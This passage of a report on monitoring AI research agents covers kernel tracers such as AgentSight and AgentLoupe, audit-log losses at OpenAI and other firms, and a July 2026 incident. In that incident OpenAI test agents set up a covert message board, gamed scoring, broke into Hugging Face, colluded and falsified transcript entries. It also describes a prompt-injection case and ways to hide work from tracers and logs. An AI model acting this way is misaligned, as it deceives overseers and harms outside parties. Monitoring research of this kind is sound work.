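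The same paper shows how a script can hide an attack. Someone adds a line to an agent's instructions, telling it to run `sync_cache.sh` before it reports its results. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server, then performs the check the user expected. The transcript contains one successful command, but the operating system's record shows a program opening a key file and connecting to the server. A developer could hide restricted research the same way, by launching a training run from a script called `run_checks.sh`.

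The command in the transcript may differ from the one that ran, because several layers of software repackage a tool call on its way to the program and any of them can alter it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, replayed commands that Claude Code and Codex had issued for six developers at a company. For safety, they replaced the program that would have run each command with one that only reported the text it received. Claude Code's Bash tool had altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text, by cutting long arguments short or merging pairs of backslashes. Where backslashes changed, the wrong command ran without a reported error 80.7% of the time.

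These commands ran on Windows, and the faults came from a Windows version of the shell, so the rate could be very different on the Linux servers that AI developers commonly use. But all ten scaffolds that Yang and colleagues measured altered some commands. When the researchers judged failures from transcripts alone, they blamed the model for 95.1% of them, although the software that handled the model's commands had caused more than half.

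### How AgentSight records an agent from outside

AgentSight, the monitor by Zheng and colleagues, collects its evidence independently of the scaffold's logs. It uses *eBPF*, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel. The administrator attaches each program to an event, such as the start of a process, and the kernel runs the program whenever that event occurs. Before accepting a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and use memory safely. This method requires no changes to the existing code of the kernel or the agent.

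AgentSight first captures two streams of data. One consists of system events, such as processes starting, opening files and connecting to the network. The other is the agent's conversation with its model, which is normally encrypted as it travels over the network. The agent's program uses a library to encrypt requests and decrypt replies. AgentSight attaches probes to the library's functions for sending and receiving, so it copies each request just before encryption and each reply just after decryption.

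AgentSight then discards most of the system events, because a busy server produces far too many to store. It tracks the agent's own process and every process that descends from it, and a filter inside the kernel passes on only events from these processes. This still works if an agent that normally downloads code with `git` unexpectedly switches to `curl`, although a fixed list of programs to watch would be easier to build.

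The third step links the model's replies to system events, using three clues:

- *Lineage*: the event comes from a process that descends from the agent.
- *Timing*: it occurs within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply.
- *Matching text*: a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the event.

For the data script, all three clues agree at the start, because the model's reply contains `python build_data.py` and a Python process opens that file a fraction of a second later. If a worker saves a file an hour later, and the model never mentioned that file, only lineage still connects it to the original command, through the Python process.

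Finally, AgentSight gives the joined record to a second language model with instructions to act as a security analyst. The model returns a written analysis and a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues tried the system on three cases. In the first, they asked an agent to download and build a software project whose documentation led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, using a command disguised as part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. In the second case, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the wrong inputs, despite receiving an error each time. The second model identified this repeated mistake as the cause of the wasted effort.

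The third case involved six agents developing software together. AgentSight captured 3,153 merged events, which showed that the agents sometimes delayed one another because they needed the same locked files. Each agent's own transcript might show only an unexplained delay.

These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how many attacks the second model would miss or how many harmless runs it would flag. They did measure the slowdown from AgentSight by running three programming tasks three times each, with and without it. The slowdown averaged 2.9%, ranging from 0.4% for compiling code to 4.9% for writing it.

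AgentSight can also capture some of the model calls that ResearchGym's modified `openai` package would miss. If the data script's workers send requests through an encryption library that AgentSight watches, it can capture the text whichever package they use. Some programs, including Claude Code, have the encryption code built into their own files, so AgentSight has to find it there first. According to the current documentation by Zheng and colleagues, it does this automatically for programs it launches.

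| What happened | Transcript | Trace of system events and encrypted model traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The script downloaded the problems | Only what it printed | The connection and the address |
| It started eight workers | Only what it printed | Eight processes, linked to their parent |
| The workers called a hosted model | Only what they printed | Requests and replies, if they used a watched library |
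| They called a model on the local GPU | Only what they printed | The model's files opening, but no prompts or replies |
| They saved the results | Only what they printed | File names and times, but not the contents |
| The agent had a reason for making the data | The engineer's request and the agent's commentary | The same text, if the agent's own model traffic was captured |

The last row could be a problem at an AI developer. If a scaffold reaches an in-house model over an unencrypted internal connection, it would bypass AgentSight's probes, and AgentSight would record only the system events.

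### Following work through files

AgentSight can miss part of an agent's work when a process that doesn't descend from the agent finishes it. For example, an agent might write a training script and schedule it for three in the morning with `cron`, a standard Linux program that starts other programs at set times. The script's process descends from `cron` rather than the agent, so AgentSight's filter discards its events. The delay between scheduling the script and running it is also far longer than half a second.

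Orchestrators often break the process tree in the same way, even when no one is trying to hide anything. In the campaign that Zhou and colleagues ran, for example, a service outside the sandboxes started the training jobs, so the jobs didn't descend from the agents that requested them.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor designed to preserve the link. It also uses eBPF to capture model traffic and system events, but attaches a numbered label to the agent's process whenever the agent sends a new prompt. New processes inherit the label from their parents. When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the label with the file, and any process that later opens or runs the file receives the label. Labels also pass through network connections. When `cron` opens the schedule that the agent changed, it receives the agent's label and passes it to the training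 script. Every recorded event carries its label, so AgentLoupe doesn't have to infer afterwards which prompt caused it.

Without limits, one label could spread to most of the machine. AgentLoupe therefore gives each independent prompt a new label and records a link to the old one. It also blocks an older label from replacing a newer one, and users can set labels to expire.

Bao and colleagues tested two attacks that cross these boundaries. In the first, an agent installed an hourly `cron` job that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. AgentLoupe used 165 log entries to trace the later network connection back to the request that had led to the job. In the second, an agent wrote a harmless test command into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions. A later session read the file and ran the command after an ordinary request from the user. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through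 the file. Research agents also pass plans and results to one another in files, so an inspector could use such links to reconstruct a project that ran over many sessions.

Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both links, but they leave direct comparisons on such cases to future work. In their tests, over five runs of each of three programming tasks, AgentLoupe slowed the work by 4.5% to 8.0% and AgentSight by 1.7% to 4.5%. They have not yet measured how often labels reach unrelated processes or fail to reach related ones. A process receives a file's label just by opening the file, so a backup program that copied the agent's files might appear to be part of the agent's research.

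*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, marking a process only after it successfully reads data from a marked file. In the paper's test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program on the same machine later read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in all 120 runs. Langfuse, recording the same work, had no entry for the unrelated program because nobody had set that program up to report to it. Agent-Warden doesn't record prompts, so its mark connects a process to an agent but not to a particular request.

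Agent-Warden's stricter rule can miss data use in AI research. It doesn't detect *memory-mapped* access, in which a program treats a file as part of its memory instead of reading it piece by piece. Training programs often load large datasets and model weights this way, so a training run could use a marked dataset without receiving the mark. AgentLoupe should catch this case because it passes on its label when the program opens the file. Agent-Warden's marks on files also disappear when the machine restarts.

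Both systems keep their labels in the kernel of a single machine. When an agent on one server requests a training job on another, an inspector would still need the orchestrator's journal to connect the job to the agent.

### Events without a purpose

A system trace can list everything a program touched without showing why. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent passed every test in all three runs. Two of the researchers read lists of the commands, files and websites involved, and flagged 16 combinations for activity unrelated to the task. In six, the agent had read the files used to grade it. But when these lists left the purpose of a run unclear, the researchers consulted the transcript.

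Fixed rules have the same weakness. Bühler and colleagues wrote rules that raised an alert when an agent read private keys, changed files outside its working folder, gained extra privileges or contacted an unapproved address. The agent carried out 18 attacks in 50 test runs, and the rules detected 14 of them with no false alarms. In the four they missed, a script added an attacker's address to the project's settings for sharing code. This was an ordinary edit in a permitted folder, and it would do harm only if the agent later sent code to that address. An edit to a training script can look equally ordinary even when the experiment is banned.

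An incident at Alibaba shows how the two kinds of evidence can be combined. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of an agent model called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal networks and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a faulty setting or a break-in. After the alerts recurred, they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent ran code.

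The firewall could not identify the cause of the activity, but the team used the timing of its alerts to search the model's logs. There they found the tool calls that had started the activity, which they had not found before the alerts. In one case, the agent had opened a tunnel to an outside address, through which someone could have entered the system. None of its tasks called for this. An inspector trying to match records like these would need the firewall and log clocks to agree.

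### When the recorder falls behind

Kernel traces can also have gaps. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich tested earlier recorders on a program that creates and deletes many small files. CamFlow lost about 66% of the relevant events and ProvBPF about 98%, because they could not keep up. The standard Linux recorder, auditd, lost none but made the program run about eight times slower. Sekar and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide a few important events by creating a flood of harmless activity.

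AgentSpy also relies partly on auditd, yet Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown. AgentSpy leaves out the most frequent events, such as reads from a file that is already open, and the agents it recorded probably spent much of their time waiting for a model to respond. With only ten runs in each condition, the test could detect only large effects. A research job that opens millions of small files would put much more strain on the recorder.

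AgentSight and AgentLoupe reduce the load in different ways, but neither paper reports how many events its system lost. An inspector would want the recorder to count the events it loses and include that count in the log. AgentLoupe does something similar for model traffic by flagging partially captured messages.

### Who controls the tracer

AgentSight works without support from the scaffold, but it needs administrator rights on the machine. Zheng and colleagues describe the places where it records as "tamper-proof boundaries". That description is reasonable for an agent with an ordinary user account, but an agent with administrator rights on the same system could stop the tracer or delete its files.

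The choice of sandbox affects how well the tracer is protected from the agent. A container shares its host's kernel, so a tracer on the host can record the processes inside the container while staying out of the agent's reach. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the tracer usually has to run inside it. AgentSpy runs its tracer inside a virtual machine and gives the agent a separate user account.

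None of this restrains the developer, who has administrator rights on both the host and the sandbox. Cui and colleagues explicitly assume that the kernel and whoever loads the tracer are trustworthy. A developer could leave the tracer off some machines, start it late or alter it to ignore certain programs. Even an honest set-up can miss some activity. AgentSpy starts recording after it has prepared the machine and stops before it collects the results. This suits a test but would leave an inspector unsure what was already installed.

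The developer also controls the saved file. By default, AgentSight stores each recording as a database in the folder where the user started it. If the reporting command finds no recording, it displays a warning and uses the agent's own session files instead. An inspector who received only the finished report could mistake these scaffold records for independent evidence from the kernel.

Cryptography can protect existing log entries from someone who later breaks into the machine. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a recorder that combines each new entry with a secret key to update a short code, then immediately replaces the key. An intruder can't recover the old keys, so an auditor can detect changes to earlier entries. But Nitro assumes that the attacker did not control the machine when it made those entries. A developer controls the machine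 from the start, so they could copy the first key and use it to produce a false log that passes the auditor's check.

Few agent tracing systems offer even Nitro's level of protection. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, found that the descriptions it reviewed did not show that anyone could detect tampering.

Developers still have their own reasons to monitor their machines. After a security incident in July 2026, for example, OpenAI planned "enhanced monitoring and alerting" for its research infrastructure. An inspector could ask for a copy of the monitoring records as the machines produce them, leaving the developer less time to change them.

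The inspector could then compare the trace with the transcripts. If a Python process ran for six hours and no transcript contains a command that led to it, an engineer may have started it by hand, or someone may have removed a transcript. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* describes a similar warning sign for OpenClaw, where a tool call appears in other logs but not in the session transcript. To hide the run, the developer would have to change both the trace and the transcripts so that every process, file and time still matched. That would be harder than editing one transcript, but a developer who planned ahead could run the job on a machine that produced neither record.

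## OpenAI's missing audit logs, November 2025 to February 2026

Records can also be lost by accident. For roughly three months, OpenAI failed to save many entries in the audit logs of its API Platform, which customers use to access its models from their own programs. These logs list administrative actions on a customer's account, such as adding a user or changing a setting. They don't include agent transcripts or the text that customers send to the models, but a similar fault could lose records of research agents.

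### How the entries disappeared

In November 2025, OpenAI split one large service into several smaller ones, each handling fewer kinds of request. When a service carried out an administrative request, it also had to send an entry to the audit log through Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs. Sending the entry required an *environment variable*, a setting given to a program when it starts. Engineers didn't set the variable correctly for one of the new services, so it dropped the audit entries for every kind of request it had taken over.

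A second, unrelated fault disrupted monitoring of the publishing process, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in log entries. It learned of the loss from a customer and opened an incident at 16:47 Pacific time on February 19, 2026. Engineers then found that OpenAI's machines had already logged errors about failed attempts to write to Kafka. They deployed a fix at 19:04 that day.

Recovering the old entries was much harder. The fault affected 18 types of event, covering API keys (the secret codes that identify a customer's programs), service accounts, invitations, organisation settings, projects, users and usage limits. OpenAI asked Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a detailed history of changes to its databases, but Azure had none. OpenAI's own system for copying database changes hadn't kept a full history either. On February 22, it began to rebuild what it could from the data it still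 had.

The rebuilt entries don't identify who performed the actions. The missing field normally holds the user or service account, the API key or login session, and details such as the IP address. OpenAI had not stored this information anywhere else and could not recover it. For six types of update, it could rebuild only the latest change to each item. Suppose one employee raised a project's usage limit in December and another changed it back in January. The rebuilt log might contain the January change, but the December change and both employees' names would be missing.

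OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes these logs as an "immutable record". Immutability protects existing entries, but the missing ones never reached the log. The same page advises customers to export copies if they need to keep them, but even daily exports would have had the same gaps. After the incident, OpenAI suggested that customers consult their own identity and change-management logs, which come from different software.

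The public notice on OpenAI's status page was one sentence about "issues with API Platform audit logs" and a link to the fuller account. It marked no component as affected. Customers could still create projects and keys throughout the incident, so checks on whether the service worked would have passed.

### From an event to a stored record

An action can appear in a log only if a designer anticipates it, a programmer writes code to record it, and someone switches that code on. The software then has to deliver the entry to the log, store it, and keep it until someone wants to read it. OpenAI's incident began with a failure to switch recording on, but any of these steps can fail without malice.

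Anticipation fails when people or agents do something the designer didn't expect, such as starting a training run outside Experiment OS's own commands.

Claude Code, for example, has a gap in its logging code. It can export a record of its activity, including the output of some tools, to a company's central logging system. According to Anthropic, it writes the event containing a tool's output only when the call succeeds. A separate event can record a failed call, but an inspector who searched only the output events would miss it.

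According to Anthropic, the same export sends nothing until someone sets an environment variable and chooses a destination. It therefore depends on the same kind of setting that OpenAI's engineers missed. A settings file in a code repository can also turn off part of the export unless an administrator has locked that setting, so a researcher who copied such a repository might turn off that part without realising it. Claude Code also doesn't pass its export settings to the programs it starts. If an agent launches a training script that has its own OpenTelemetry logging, someone must configure the script separately or its events may never reach the central system. Claude Code also keeps its own session transcript, so a record of what the agent did may still exist if the export fails.

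Audit events can go undelivered because logging competes with the service for resources. *Incident Review* (2026), from the software hosting company GitLab, describes an afternoon in May when a surge of audit events threatened to exhaust the memory of the company's job queue system. The same kind of job had caused a serious failure a week earlier. Engineers first postponed the jobs, which appears to have made the queue grow faster, and then told the system to discard them. For about three hours, GitLab dropped these events for every customer that used audit event streaming. The review calls this "the correct call", because a wider outage would have been worse. Engineers at an AI developer might make the same choice if logging threatened to stop a large training run.

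This problem also affects systems that are not overloaded. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring software caused the loss of some customers' security logs in 2024, including logs from products that customers use to detect attacks.

Storage problems can directly affect records of experiment launches. Many companies run AI jobs with Kubernetes, an orchestrator that starts containers and assigns them to machines. On November 24, 2026, CoreWeave, a cloud provider that rents out AI chips, announced it was failing to retain some Kubernetes audit records in two of its US zones. Pingoru's *CoreWeave* (2026) reproduces the first notice, which mentions gaps in the history of "resource changes and permission updates" but gives no cause. Smaller losses can also occur in normal operation because CoreWeave may shorten or drop any log line that exceeds its size limit.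 A scaffold that wrote a long prompt or script as a single line could exceed that limit.

Stored log entries may be deleted before an inspector sees them. CoreWeave aims to keep 99.999% of audit logs for three months and 99.999% of other logs for seven days. An inspector who visited once a year and relied on this storage would find only about the last three months of audit logs and the last week of other logs. Customers can keep logs longer by forwarding them elsewhere, but they have to set this up before the logs are deleted. Transcripts stored inside a container can disappear sooner if the container resets, as happened in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

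A retention target such as 99.999% may also give the wrong impression of what a failure would look like. OpenAI lost the original entries for whole categories of action over several months, and an overall average would hide such a gap if those categories made up a small share of all entries. If losses at the target rate were spread evenly, an inspector would miss one entry in 100,000 and could still reconstruct almost everything.

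### When an empty log looks normal

During the incident, a customer who searched the log for new API keys might have found none, whether or not anyone had created one.

To tell the two apart, the customer would need a count of events from a source that the fault hadn't affected, such as the database of API keys. If the database listed 40 keys created in January and the log contained no entries for them, the log would be incomplete. This comparison is less useful for actions that leave no lasting change, such as changing a setting and then changing it back.

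Numbering log entries makes some losses detectable. Anthropic's Claude Code numbers its exported events, starting from zero each time it starts. If a logging system receives event 40 and then event 44, three events are probably missing. But there is no gap in the numbers if the last few events before a crash are lost, if nothing arrives from a session, or if the code doesn't record an action. Hash chains, which link entries so that removing one is detectable, also can't reveal actions the software never recorded.

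The count must also come through a separate route. OpenAI's second fault, in the publishing path for audit logs, disrupted both the recording and the monitoring. If an orchestrator counts its own journal entries, a job that bypasses the orchestrator will be missing from both the journal and the count.

For some research, accelerator-level logging could provide the second count. If the chips in a data center recorded 500 training runs and the orchestrator's journal listed 480 launches, an inspector could ask about the other 20 without knowing what they were for. Work done only on CPUs would not appear in the accelerator logs.

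OpenAI doesn't explain how the customer noticed the problem, but customers have an advantage over an inspector. An administrator who has just created a project knows the log should have an entry for it. An inspector doesn't know which experiments a developer ran last month, and the employees who do know may have no reason to look for them in the log.

### Programs that agents write

Research agents write many of the programs they run, so they also choose much of what those programs log. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) compared logging in 4,550 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) by agents with logging in 3,276 by people, across 81 open-source projects.

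Four of the projects had no logging changes. In 45 of the other 77, or 58.4%, agents changed logging code in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did. The typical difference was modest, at about 16%. Where both groups changed logging, agents made about 30% more logging changes per thousand lines of altered code, largely because their pull requests were smaller. In large pull requests, the two groups' rates were nearly identical.

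Agents logged errors fairly similarly to people. They differed more in routine messages about a program's progress, and in about a third of the projects people put more logging inside loops than agents did. These were general software projects, so agents may behave differently when they write training code. If they behave the same way, the gap would matter to an inspector, because a training program is mostly one long loop and a successful experiment may produce no errors to log.

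Asking agents for better logs did not reliably produce them. Ouatiti and colleagues could see a task description or a file of standing instructions for 1,308 of the agents' pull requests, and only 61 of these (4.7%) came with an instruction about logging. The abstract reports that agents failed to comply with constructive requests 67% of the time, but that figure appears to rest on only 15 instructions in task descriptions, of which agents followed five. Agents followed three of 36 standing instructions to add logs, though some may never have received the file. These samples are too small for a precise failure rate, but they give little support to an agreement that relied on telling agents to keep good records.

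People made 72.5% of the later changes to logging in the agents' pull requests, usually without commenting on the problem in a review. Ouatiti and colleagues call these people "silent janitors". The finding is less striking given that people made 99.5% of such changes in pull requests written by people, and that agents' logging was revised slightly less often. Still, if agents take over more of the work and fewer people read the code, people may no longer be there to repair the logs.

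The agents in this study used models from the era of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are long out of date. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model had to build 200 systems of small, connected services. The researchers then caused failures, such as shutting down a database or setting a clock wrong, and searched the logs for a message that identified the problem.

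| Model | Faults with a specific log message | Counting only systems that ran | All systems, after guidance on logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.95% | 6.56% | 13.62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.32% | 8.28% | 7.31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.99% | 20.62% | 16.53% |

Many of the systems produced plenty of logs, but the entries described ordinary requests, not the fault. A service with a wrong clock, for instance, might keep reporting successful requests. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed some valid messages. They also didn't run the same test on systems written by people, so the low rates aren't evidence that people would have done better.

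In a separate test, Tao and colleagues removed the logging and other monitoring code from existing programs and asked the models to restore it. The models were better at finding where a message belonged than at choosing what it should contain. When the researchers explicitly asked GPT-5.5 for better monitoring, it wrote more than twice as many statements, but a smaller share of their content matched the original. An inspector who judged a developer's records by volume could therefore be misled.

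Ouatiti and colleagues recommend automatic checks that reject code without adequate logging. An orchestrator could apply the same idea by refusing to launch a training program unless it records its data, settings and results in a required format. This would catch an agent that failed to log something the designers had thought to require. It would be much harder to check automatically that a message such as "evaluation complete" described what the program had done.

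### What OpenAI repaired

OpenAI restored the missing setting and changed its software so that a failure to publish an entry now produces a visible error. It also began recording the person or account responsible in the affected database records. If the log fails again, OpenAI should have a second source for the information it lost this time.

The most useful fix for an inspector is redundant monitoring for unexpected drops in each type of event. If it had been running in November 2025, it would probably have detected the fault soon after the service split, because entries for the affected requests would have fallen sharply. Each type should be counted separately because growth in one could otherwise hide the disappearance of another.

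Rare events are harder to monitor this way. Suppose a developer changes who may use its largest cluster twice a month on average, and the changes occur independently at a steady rate. The chance of a month with no changes is

$$e^{-2} \approx 0.14,$$

or about one month in seven. An empty month would be weak evidence of a fault, and an alarm that sounded every time would soon lose its value. For an event that normally occurs thousands of times a day, even an hour without entries would be suspicious.

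A volume alarm also needs a history to compare against. If a developer never recorded a certain kind of experiment, or never connected a new scaffold to the logging system, the count would always be zero, so there would be no drop to detect.

OpenAI runs the new monitoring, decides what counts as an unexpected drop and receives the alerts. Customers benefit because OpenAI has good commercial reasons to repair an accidental loss. An inspector checking a research agreement would need the daily counts for each event type as soon as the developer produced them, and notice of any change to the services that publish entries. The inspector could then have asked in November 2025 why several types of event had suddenly become rare. But a developer that wanted to hide the gap could also invent the counts, unless the inspector had a meter or log that the developer did not control.

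## The records of the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. On July 8, some agents began leaving messages for one another on that server. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board, mostly to look for ways to cheat on tasks that had been made impossible by mistake. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 of them took part in breaking into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. No person had told them to, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20.

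OpenAI ran these agents in its research environment and kept the same kinds of records it would keep for research agents, although the agents weren't doing AI research. Outside investigators then had to work out from those records what the agents had done and why, which is close to an inspector's job.

The investigators and OpenAI published separate reports on August 26. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 91 and 37 pages, respectively. The investigators' report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. However, OpenAI set the dates they could study, supplied all the internal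 records and could redact confidential details from their report. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems, and they had no access to the unreleased research model that powered about 95% of the agents.

### What the transcripts contained

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Each contained an agent's commands, their results, and the agent's raw reasoning, which is the text the model generated before it acted. The investigators also received a copy of the message board, which had about 1.2 million entries. The agents had split large files across hundreds or thousands of entries, so the board held roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, plus some entries that the investigators couldn't classify.

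These records showed that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task and continued anyway, while at least one decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered warning a person, but none did.

The agents' reasoning was most useful for working out why they had joined. Wijk and colleagues had an AI reader label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classed 97 as interested in how the test was scored, 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Asked to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose scoring for about 60% and solutions or records of other agents' attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

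Without the transcripts, an outsider would struggle to understand the agents' interest in scoring. Many of them already had the correct answers, but they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and assumed that OpenAI would also check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so they could have submitted the answers days earlier and passed.

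OpenAI's technical report describes the break-in mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day, puts more weight on the agents' concern with scoring. An agent that copied a private dataset from Hugging Face could have had either aim, and an operating-system trace would look the same in both cases. People can describe the purpose of the same actions differently even when they have the agents' reasoning.

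### Missing times and missing activity

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. Without times for individual actions, it was hard to tell which agent had made a discovery and which had copied it.

Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock, for example by asking its computer for the date. Some agents had learned the time from websites that they should not have been able to reach. If an agent saw the time at steps *a* and *b*, the estimated time of a step *k* between them is

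$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b-t_a).$$

Suppose an agent saw that it was 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 110. The formula then puts step 104 at 14:04.

The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. But known times tended to occur close together, which made the test easier than the real task. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, so some of the information missing from the transcripts did exist.

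The method would probably work less well for research agents, because the formula assumes that all steps take equally long. If a training job at step 101 took nine of the ten minutes in the example, step 104 would really have happened after 14:09. Many research jobs, like those of Zhou and colleagues, take much longer, so an estimate could easily be wrong by an hour. To match transcripts to accelerator logs, an inspector would need the scaffold to record the time of every action, as Inspect already does for model calls.

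Some activity was missing altogether. Sometimes an agent's container reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript and of the agent's own memory, but not the messages it had already posted. One agent later found its own messages on the board and wrote that it did not remember sending them. Other transcripts ended before the agent had stopped working. The investigators estimated from the timing of the resets that these had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents discovered the board.

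The copy of the main board did not include all of the agents' communication. The agents had set up a smaller board hours earlier in another part of the package server, and some passed files through outside services or through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the server. The investigators found this plausible but did not check it carefully. Their searches of the transcripts suggested that agents had sent only a small minority of messages outside the server.

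### Tracing 100 messages back to their authors

To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators randomly picked 100 messages posted on the message board between July 7 and 13, excluding file fragments. They then had an AI reader search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each message and the exact action that posted it.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
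| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased the action | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent that had probably written a script that sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, probably because one message sent by a script appears twice. The counts in the report's text add up to 100: 93 exact matches, six messages linked to an agent but not to the exact action, and one with no known author.

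Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. Those estimates are reasonable, but they are based on a small sample of 100 messages. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97% for 93 matches out of 100, and starts just below 95% for 99 out of 100.

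The AI reader's errors add to the uncertainty. In an earlier version of this check, the investigators traced three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and traced six of the same 15. True coverage could therefore be higher than a search finds, although a reader could also match a message to the wrong agent.

The earlier check also showed how much the choice of transcripts mattered. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of particular steps in the attack. The investigators suspected that these covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the investigators' analysis on a larger sample and estimated the share at about 30%. It then searched simply for any agent that had used the board and supplied the resulting 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

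OpenAI's first selection of transcripts left out most of the activity. This was not necessarily in bad faith, since OpenAI was still investigating and had searched for the most obvious evidence. The investigators could not tell from the transcripts how much was missing, but they could estimate it using a second record of the same events. They did not learn that some transcripts contained false entries until their third visit, when they had the larger set and ran a new search for tampering.

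An inspector could do something similar with a developer's research agents by picking experiment launches at random from an orchestrator's journal and looking for each one in the transcripts. The result would apply only to activity recorded in the journal. In the OpenAI case, an agent that never used the message board could not have appeared in the sample, and the search that selected the transcripts would have missed it too.

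The check also assumes that the board was intact. OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the package server. The investigators found that agents had tried to edit or delete messages, but found no attempts that succeeded. They thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board much, but could not rule it out.

### The cost and errors of AI readers

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. OpenAI provided the usage credits and raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The investigators estimate they used about $400,000 in credits. That is roughly $300 per transcript, compared with 59 cents for ResearchGym's auditing agent. The OpenAI transcripts were often longer, and the investigators searched them repeatedly, including 12 searches of the full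 set for different kinds of behaviour.

The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often left out the most important findings. One reader missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for false entries missed those in the transcript of the agent that started the main board. The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

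Small changes in the instructions could also change the results. One search found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of interfering with the scoring, found around 50%. Reporting only one of these numbers could be misleading.

The AI readers' judgement may also have been biased. An agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described it as a harmless test. One AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader then suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so their report may describe the agents' behaviour too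 charitably.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the online forum LessWrong, called this "laughably unacceptable" if the models really were scheming together. The investigators acknowledge the problem. They noticed no lies in the analysis but are not confident they would have detected any.

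The objection is strongest for findings that depend on the AI reader's honesty, such as the rarity of attempts to deceive people. It matters less where a person can check an answer quickly, for example by looking at a message and the command that posted it. A model from another developer would have been a safer reader, but OpenAI might not have allowed confidential transcripts to leave its systems. An inspector and a developer could agree in advance to use a separate model that runs on the developer's premises.

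### A conflict over false entries

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified a few entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all apparently as small tests. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate these records, but that none affected the logs "that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Neither report explains how both statements can be true, given that OpenAI supplied the transcripts containing the false entries.

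They would be compatible if OpenAI's graders and monitors used a different log from the one the investigators received. The investigators doubted this, at least for graders, because they guessed that a grader would have used transcripts like theirs. OpenAI might instead have meant only attempts to change earlier entries, and the investigators found no successful ones in the period they studied.

The statement could also be true because nothing was reading these logs. In OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, no grader examined the transcripts, and OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on the test. But the statement seems to cover more than this one test, so this explanation may not be enough.

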